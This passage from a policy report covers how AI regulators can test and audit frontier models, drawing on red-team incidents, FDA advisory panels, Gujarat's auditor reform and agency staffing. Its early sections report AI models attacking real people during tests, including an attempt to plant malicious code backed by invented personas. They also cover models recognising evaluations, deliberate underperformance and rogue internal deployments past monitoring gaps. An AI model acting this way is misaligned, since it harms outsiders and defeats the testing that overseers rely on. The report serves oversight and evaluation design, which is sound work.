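A red team can cause the kind of harm it is looking for. In July 2026 AISI ran 122 tests with seven models to compare two simulated networks. To measure the models' full ability, it had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the tests, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 tests.

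In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the code contained malware (SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026)), and the attempt failed. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

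The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test itself. AISI had also misconfigured some runs, so the task appeared impossible without going out of bounds, and it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. But models misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

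AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it was resuming most of its work, having tightened its control of internet access, added monitoring during runs and changed how it designs tests (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). Anthropic also paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for about a month, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). A regulator that depended on Anthropic's consent would presumably have had to wait too.

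Developers have had similar accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems because a testing partner had mistakenly given the models internet access. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. It found the fourth only when it was assembling records to share with METR and noticed a set that the search had missed. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious. A developer that reports its incidents honestly may therefore still miss one, and an outside request for the records can help uncover it.

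An agency that commissions a red team should ask beforehand who will watch the runs, what the model can reach and how quickly someone can shut it down. Asking these questions takes no technical training, and good answers would have addressed several of the weaknesses at AISI.

### Models that recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models a mixture of test material and ordinary conversations and asked which was which. The best model did far better than chance, though not as well as people. Test environments also contain clues. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sealed environments had worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

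This awareness makes it hard to tell whether newer models are safer. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of AISI's simulated challenges, while later Anthropic models did so in 1 per cent or fewer. But the later models' outputs also mentioned far more often that the model might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Mythos 5's outputs mentioned this in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising the test.

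Järviniemi and colleagues found a related trend in OpenAI's models, which have become more likely to treat their surroundings as simulated. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its tool results were fabricated rose from less than 10 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

A model may behave better than usual if it suspects someone is testing its alignment, in which case the test understates the danger. It may also behave worse because it thinks its victims are imaginary, and the test then overstates the danger. Developers can use this second possibility to dismiss a bad result, but the July incident is a reason not to let them do so automatically, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the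 model says it is in a simulation.

They also found that a model's answers to questions can be a poor guide to its actions. They restarted the July task from just before the attack, with a simulated internet, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With enough of this information, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it continued attacking in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A developer that tested the model only with questions about right and wrong could have reported an excellent score.

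A model may also hide what it can do. In a study from December 2025, one AISI team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried ten methods but could not reliably identify them. Retraining a model on correct answers did bring out hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. A red team can use this check only if it can retrain the model.

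A regulator's own tests have all these problems, perhaps more severely than a developer's. A developer can make its tests realistic by drawing on its customers' conversations, which a regulator usually doesn't have. Both can at least report how often the model appeared to recognise each test, and give separate results for the runs in which it didn't. This is only a partial remedy, because a model might recognise a test without this showing in its output.

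### What outside testers have found

AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that safeguards were improving. The time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to hours, but they succeeded against every system they tested. Their success refutes any claim that a tested model's safeguards were unbreakable, though it does not show how often criminals get past them.

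METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. The companies let METR test their internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine unpublished evidence.

METR concluded that agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic found that agents had broad permissions and that there were gaps in the monitoring. He also found that the models were too bad at key parts of the process to cause meaningful damage yet. That last finding applies to the models of February and March, and METR ran a second exercise from August to October.

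The companies could approve which private evidence METR published. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing the companies withheld from publication was important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but the statement is more useful than a redacted page with no explanation.

In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR says its deep access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It also considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than testing each model when it goes on sale, at least for risks from models with bad goals. A test at release comes too late for a model the company has already been using internally. In October, AISI also warned that risks were emerging during development. A regulator whose powers begin only when a model goes on sale could not order a test then.

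## Expert panels and outside auditors

An agency that cannot run its own tests, or cannot interpret the results, can consult a panel of outside experts or rely on an auditor who examines the developer's claims from inside the company. Either arrangement can fail even if the experts are excellent, so an official should find out who chose them, who pays them, what they could see, and whether anyone has to act on their conclusions.

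### FDA advisory committees

Before the FDA decides on a drug, it can convene an advisory committee of physicians, statisticians and other specialists, usually with one representative for patients and one for consumers. The agency picks the members, pays them and writes the questions they answer. Members read briefing documents, hear from the company, FDA reviewers and the audience at a public meeting, and then vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

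The FDA usually follows the votes of its advisory committees. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings held from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the FDA had approved 97 per cent of the new drugs that received a positive vote (142 of 147) and declined to approve 67 per cent of those that received a negative one (40 of 60).

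The second figure overstates how readily the FDA overrules its advisers. A year after a negative vote, the agency was still withholding approval of the drug in 88 per cent of cases. When it eventually approved such a drug, the median wait was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive vote, and by then the company may have had new evidence. But the FDA rarely asked the committee to review any new evidence. It held a second vote on only eight drugs, and the committee switched from no to yes on six of them.

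This agreement does not prove that the committees influence the FDA. Daval and colleagues note that the advisers may just be predicting what the agency would have done anyway, or the agency may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. The FDA can also choose not to consult a committee. The number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and an earlier study they cite found that the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021. In July 2026, BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) reported that Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner at the time, had decided to restore routine use of the committees. The FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new members that September.

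A panel's public hearing might be as useful to an AI agency as the panel's vote. FDA meetings sometimes reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. An official with no technical training could watch a specialist question a developer and notice which answers the specialist does not accept.

### The aducanumab vote

The best-known clash between the FDA and its advisers concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials of the same design and stopped both in 2019 after an early analysis predicted failure. When the company added later data, patients on the high dose in one trial seemed to decline more slowly, but those in the other trial did not. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain.

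The FDA and Biogen had written the main briefing document together, so the committee did not get the usual separate critique from the agency, although an FDA statistician's dissent was attached. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway for its effect on amyloid plaques, a basis for approval it had not asked the committee to vote on. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study of committee votes with Daval. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage mostly to patients in trials, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it would abandon the drug.

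The problem was that the agency changed the question after its advisers had answered it. An agency is entitled to overrule its advisers, and weak sales do not prove that its decision was wrong. An AI agency could commit to publishing the question before a panel meets, and to going back to the panel if it later wants to accept a submission for a different reason.

### Who gets a vote

Experts who know a product well have often worked for the company that makes it. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter compared the declared interests of 1,379 committee members with their votes from 1997 to 2011.

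Members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote its way than members with no ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49. If members with no ties voted for the company half the time, those with ties only to the company would do so about 60 per cent of the time. For members who had served on advisory boards for that company alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would mean about 83 per cent on the same assumption. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. The study could not establish that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may invite people who already like their products onto their boards.

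*Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes research that found conflicts had little practical effect on vote outcomes. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a few biased members change the result only if the vote is close.

Conflicts can also be indirect. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) looked at 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. In 38 per cent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. In 11 per cent, the group took money from the company whose drug was under review. Members often did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting. The FDA's disclosure form covers them in a section headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 per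 cent of the form and does not mention ties to organisations. An AI agency that wants civil society on its panels should ask directly who funds each member's employer.

A dispute in July 2026 showed how much an expert panel depends on who appoints its members. The FDA asked a committee whether specialist pharmacies should be allowed to make certain peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject hoping to sleep better or heal faster. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wanted looser restrictions. His office had nominated eight new members, six of whom had sold peptide products, according to a New York Times report cited in OrthoAtlanta's *FDA Advisers Dismiss Safety Warnings, Back Four Peptide Treatments*. The FDA added several more experts that week, including academics, PBS reported.

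The committee backed two of the peptides by 8 votes to 6 with one abstention, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*. One changed vote would have produced a tie. In *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, Semuels (2026) calls it highly unusual for the committee to go against the advice of FDA staff, as it did here. The health department said that every member had passed the usual ethics review, but such a review checks people one at a time, so a minister can still choose a panel whose members mostly agree with him. Fortune (2026) noted that the vote was not binding but would probably embolden Kennedy.

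### The reactor safety committee

The US nuclear regulator has less freedom to decide when to ask for advice. In 1956 its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, was considering Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's outside advisers wrote that they did not have enough information to be confident that the reactor would be safe at that site. The commission allowed construction to begin anyway and did not publish the advice.

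Congress responded in 1957 by writing the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards into law and requiring it to review every application for a power reactor and make its reports public. In 1966 part of Fermi 1's fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. Nobody was hurt, and the accident does not prove that the advisers had foreseen that particular failure.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints up to 15 part-time members to the committee for four-year terms. The committee has its own staff and can take up subjects without being asked. The commission may reject the committee's advice, but the public can read it and ask why it was rejected.

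The committee has also proved hard to remove. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to cut it to the minimum the law requires and to focus its reviews on new or unusual issues, but abolishing it would take an act of Congress. A legislature could protect an AI panel in the same way by requiring the panel to report on every model above a set threshold.

### The EU's Scientific Panel

Under the AI Act, the European Commission selects a panel of up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, take no instructions from anyone, and publish a declaration of their interests. These rules are stricter about industry ties than the FDA's, which allow waivers.

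Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents or test the model, but it doesn't have to.

An alert from the panel could be very useful to an office with few specialists. The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, a much lower standard than the Commission must normally meet before it can restrict a model. A reasoned alert would give an official grounds for ordering an evaluation of the model and make doing nothing harder to defend.

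The panel's weakness is that its members have no automatic right to see a developer's confidential evidence. They can ask the Commission to request information on their behalf, but they must show why they need it. Without such a request, they have much the same access as any outside academic.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the panel's leaders met the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, to discuss how the three bodies could work together. This was preparatory work, and a better measure of the panel will be whether it sends alerts and what the AI Office does with them. Uuk also says the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, and about reports that new models are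 becoming technically harder to monitor. Panel members could help officials judge whether the companies' answers are adequate.

### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor can see much more than a panel that meets for a day or two, but the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator to change the arrangement for some factories but not others (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

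Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. The system had many of the safeguards that reformers usually propose. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

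The audit system still worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. The regulator barely read the reports because it did not trust them.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over two years. The researchers randomly selected half of the plants for the new system, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

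| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central fund |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" results in audits over repeat readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

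"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for dust. Duflo and colleagues collected repeat readings from old-system plants near the end of the experiment for comparison, and these put the figure at 59 per cent. Duflo and colleagues think auditors chose figures just below the limit because these showed compliance without attracting attention.

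Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new system. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28 per cent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution where the regulator was prepared to punish it. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities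 in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of cases just above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. But reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They warn that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat adopted the main reforms in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors so that neither they nor the regulator's officials can influence the choice.

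### What an AI regulator could copy

Most of the Gujarat reform required no scientific knowledge from the regulator. A clerk can run a random draw, and a finance department can collect a fee from every developer and pay auditors from the pooled money. Even for the repeat checks, which others carried out, an official only had to compare two numbers.

Checking a modest number of an auditor's results can discourage a lot of cheating. If an auditor invents ten results and a second team repeats a random fifth of the auditor's tests, the team has an 89 per cent chance of checking at least one of the invented results.

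Three differences make the reform harder to apply to AI. First, a dust reading is a number with a legal limit, while an AI auditor's main conclusion is often a judgement, such as whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model completes a cyberattack, but two careful auditors may honestly disagree about what the result means. Bonuses for agreeing with the second team would be a mistake here, since they would reward auditors for guessing what others will think.

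Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can audit a frontier developer. A random draw from three candidates offers little protection if all three hope to work for the same companies. An auditor also needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where this learning takes a long time, so an AI regulator might draw a new auditor every three years.

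The other difference is that the Gujarat regulator had the legal power to tell a plant which auditor to admit, whereas an AI developer in Britain or the United States could decline to take part if it disliked the auditor drawn for it.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors, proposes that auditors examine an AI company as a whole, including its security, its internal use of models and how its managers make safety decisions. It describes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

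| Level | What it means | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and assesses the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
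| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If a submission cites an outside audit, an official who could not perform one can still use this scale to ask which level the audit reached. A developer can receive a favourable report at the lowest level despite serious concealment, so the agency should not rely on such a report to settle whether the developer has left something out. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports drew on much more than public information, but still depended on the company's cooperation.

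*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop holding, because an update could make a report misleading within days. To protect auditors' independence, it recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It is less definite about payment, and calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the developer pay. The Gujarat results suggest that changing who pays should come first, since the older rules there already included rotation and certification.

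The proposal also recommends a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. That board's record shows why such a body is useful. In 2023 its inspectors judged that in about 46 per cent of the company audits they examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

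Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might sell audits, so they would benefit if governments required more audits. That is a reason to examine the proposal in detail, though few other people know enough about such audits to have written it.

### Licensed verifiers

Some proposals would give private organisations a larger role. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark suggested in 2023 that governments should license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Dean Ball's 2025 framework for private governance would make participation voluntary, and developers who earned a certificate would gain some protection from lawsuits over what their customers do. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify developers, and certification would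 have helped a developer defend itself in court. The bill did not become law that year. Supporters now usually call these bodies independent verification organisations.

Licensing private verifiers would spare a government from having to evaluate every model. The government would set the outcomes it wants and withdraw the licences of verifiers that perform badly. Private verifiers could also pay higher salaries than a government and change their methods more quickly.

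But a developer that can choose its verifier has the same reason as a Gujarat factory to choose a lenient one, and protection from lawsuits makes the certificate more valuable. The government is supposed to prevent this by watching results, which is difficult when the worst outcomes are rare. If a careful verifier's clients have one serious incident every 40 years and a careless verifier's clients have one every 20, regulators would need decades to tell the two verifiers apart. They would have to judge the quality of the verifiers' work instead, for example by repeating some of their tests, which requires some of the expertise they had hoped to do without. Legislators who favour licensing could at least have the government assign verifiers and withhold legal protection from any developer that concealed evidence from its verifier.

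### Which audits to keep in government

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, finance and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. It finds that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves when the risks are severe and uncertain, when checking a claim is expensive, and when the auditor needs sensitive information.

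On that basis they recommend that governments take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could handle black-box tests and audits of a company's management and security, where other industries have long experience.

The comparison describes how governments divide this work but does not measure whether the division produces better audits, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Agencies that follow the recommendation would also have to run the tests that require the most expertise themselves, which is a problem for an agency that has little.

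Stein and colleagues offer a partial way round this by separating an audit into three tasks: designing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In nuclear cybersecurity, the plant's own staff help to collect evidence, but public bodies judge it. An AI agency could similarly hire a contractor to run difficult tests and keep the final judgement, if it chose and paid the contractor and received the full records. Their analysis also suggests that the terms of hiring matter more than whether an auditor is private. An auditor has a reason to do good work if its next contract depends on the government, but a reason to be lenient if it depends on the developer.

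### Too few independent experts

All these arrangements need people who understand frontier AI and do not depend on its developers. The FDA has struggled with the same shortage of independent experts for decades. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* recounts that a commissioner asked for advice on conflicts of interest because the issue was affecting the agency's ability to use its committees at all. The FDA responded by allowing exceptions. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, it could waive a conflict if the financial interest was unlikely to affect the integrity of the person's services and the need for those services outweighed the conflict.

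Suppose 40 people in a country know how to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and 30 of them have recently worked for or taken money from an AI developer. Excluding all 30 leaves ten, some of whom will be busy or unwilling. A narrower rule would exclude only people with ties to the developer under review. If there are eight of them, 32 remain. Pham-Kanter's results support the narrower rule, because the bias she found was among people tied to only one company.

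Her results may not fully apply to AI. On a drug committee, someone with ties to a competitor may have a reason to be strict, which helps offset any loyalty to the applicant. But rival AI developers may all favour the same easy test, so an expert paid by three of them may be reasonably fair about one company's model and still biased about the standard all three must meet. An agency could therefore apply the narrow rule to reviews of a single model and a stricter rule to panels that set thresholds or approve test methods.

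A regulator can use experts with conflicts of interest without letting them vote. A former employee of the developer may be the only person who knows that a certain test usually gives misleading results. The panel can question that person in public and then deliberate alone. The voters could include statisticians, safety engineers and biologists from outside the AI industry, since many of the flaws reviewers have found in safety submissions were in definitions, surveys and reasoning.

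Panel members with no financial ties can still be biased. The National Academies separately discuss "intellectual bias", where a member is already convinced about the matter in question. Someone who has argued for years that frontier AI is too dangerous to release, or that the dangers are imaginary, may be unable to weigh a submission fairly. Such a person would be more useful arguing a position to the panel than voting on it.

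## Building technical capacity inside government

An agency that hires auditors and convenes panels still has to choose them, write their questions and decide what their answers mean. Nuclear regulators call an organisation that can do this an intelligent customer. In Britain, a company that runs a nuclear site may buy safety analysis, but the regulator expects it to keep enough expertise of its own to specify the work, supervise it and judge the result. Similarly, under the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards, regulators may take outside advice, but they remain responsible for their decisions and must keep the core competence to make them.

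### What an agency cannot buy

Agency staff don't need to be able to run a trial to find its weaknesses. Suppose an agency pays a laboratory to test whether a model helps novices with a harmless task that resembles a step in making a biological weapon. Three of the 20 novices who use the model succeed, compared with one of the 20 who work without it, and the laboratory correctly reports no statistically significant effect. Chance could easily produce that gap, but a statistician at the agency would know that such a small trial would usually miss a model that tripled a novice's chance of success. A biologist would ask whether the task included the troubleshooting that normally defeats novices, and a machine-learning engineer would ask whether the model had refused to help.

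An agency covering the EU's four main categories of large-scale harm would need a specialist in each, plus a statistician, a machine-learning engineer and a safety engineer. Having two of each, so that one resignation doesn't leave a gap, would take 14 people. This is a rough minimum for an agency that can buy everything else, and a heavy workload would raise it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost this ability at a critical point in its review of the Boeing 737 MAX. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

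Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It originally worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but still let it act on a single sensor. By then the FAA had handed much of the approval to Boeing, and key FAA staff did not know how powerful MCAS had become. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

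An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. In 2021 Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements. More staff might not have uncovered the deception, but a regulator that understood the system would have had reason to ask what had changed since Boeing first described it. An AI agency can ask the same about any model that a developer has updated since testing it.

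In 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating approval of critical design features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to them. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), the longer version of Stein and colleagues' comparison of auditing systems, reports that the FAA had about 1,800 staff for this kind of work. An agency with that many staff can still have a gap in the team that a particular review depends on.

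### Three government bodies compared

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical; about 250 in all in August 2025 | More than 140, about 40 of them in the safety unit | Less than a third of the UK institute's |
| Money | £66m a year | €46.5m (2025 figure, possibly not annual) | $10m a year, or about $15m with a loan |
| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 | About $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, lightly taxed | Ordinary federal scale reached about $195,000 in 2025 |
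| Who can apply | Almost any nationality for many technical posts | EU citizens | US citizens |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement, or by legal demand on stated grounds | By agreement |
| Power to stop a release | No | Yes, on stated grounds | No |

The British institute, AISI, has the most people and money for testing, and says it has priority use of more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Its parent department, DSIT, reports access agreements with the major frontier developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered, and none from the US centre. The comparison is imperfect because developers choose what to publish and some American findings may be secret.

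AISI depends on developers' consent for access to their models. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A gap that long could cover the whole period in which a test might influence a release. A British law requiring access before sale would at least have given developers a reason to refuse the White House's request.

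The EU AI Office has legal powers but few people to use them. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36. A September New York Times article, cited in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), put the safety unit at about 40. None of these accounts explains the difference. People may have left between the counts, or the lower figure may exclude some support staff. Either way, the EU has roughly 40 people for this work.

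The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That target covers only these models, so it isn't comparable with the 140 people in the whole office. It may include people outside the safety unit, in which case the increase would be less than fourfold. Before its powers took effect, the office had trouble getting access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. It can now demand access, but the safety unit's 40 people can carry out only a few thorough evaluations at once.

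The US centre, CAISI, is much smaller than AISI. ABC News puts its budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer puts it at just over a sixth because it counts a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. Transformer also describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but says its evaluations had little influence on the administration's decision to restrict Mythos.

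In June 2026 officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models but continue evaluating them internally, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some assessments of Chinese models were still published. Khanna's letter to the commerce secretary (2026) cites a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, published in July, and NIST, the centre's parent institute, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2 on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The pause therefore seems to matter most for American models. Federal officials can still use unpublished results, but a state agency such as California's, which cannot test models itself, loses a free source of evidence.

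The centre still had no permanent head in November, and the White House has become more involved in running it. Recruitment has also stopped; on 30 September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams and said that none was hiring. More money would help, but the centre would also need a legal mandate and a right to publish before outsiders could rely on it.

### How many people would be enough

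Stein and colleagues estimate that large jurisdictions such as the US and the EU may need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI. They counted the staff who do comparable work at American regulators and scaled each number to the size of the US generative AI industry, which they valued at $25 billion in 2024.

| Field | Actual staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
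| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |

The results for these four fields range from 100 to 2,000 auditors. The nuclear figure is so high because those 40 people cover a market that the scaled numbers imply is worth only $500 million to $800 million. Stein and colleagues call the estimate simplistic and acknowledge that an industry's size does not necessarily determine how many audits it needs. If AI revenue quadrupled, the method would call for four times as many auditors, even if there were no more developers or models to check.

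They also assume that a demanding test for a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, which allows a rough check of the "hundreds" estimate. Testing for four threats would then take up to 48 people for one developer, or up to 240 for five developers at once. The EU's safety unit has slightly fewer than 48 people, and AISI has between 48 and 240 technical staff. "Hundreds" is therefore plausible if several developers release models in the same month, but an agency that can make developers wait could manage with fewer.

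IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that each technical employee at the US centre would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, 200 specialists would cost $70 million a year before the agency bought any computing power. IFP puts the cost of a fully equipped centre at $84 million a year and a limited one at $26 million, close to the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes $67–155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set it up. IFP's figure is close to AISI's budget, but this is only weak support for the estimate because IFP used AISI's staffing as a benchmark.

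Agencies have to budget for computing power as well as salaries, or their experts may be unable to run realistic tests.

### Pay and hiring rules

Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Governments cannot match that, but they can offer more than an ordinary official's salary. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, lists a salary of up to £145,000, made up of £74,605 in base pay and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The allowance nearly doubles the base pay without changing the civil service pay scale.

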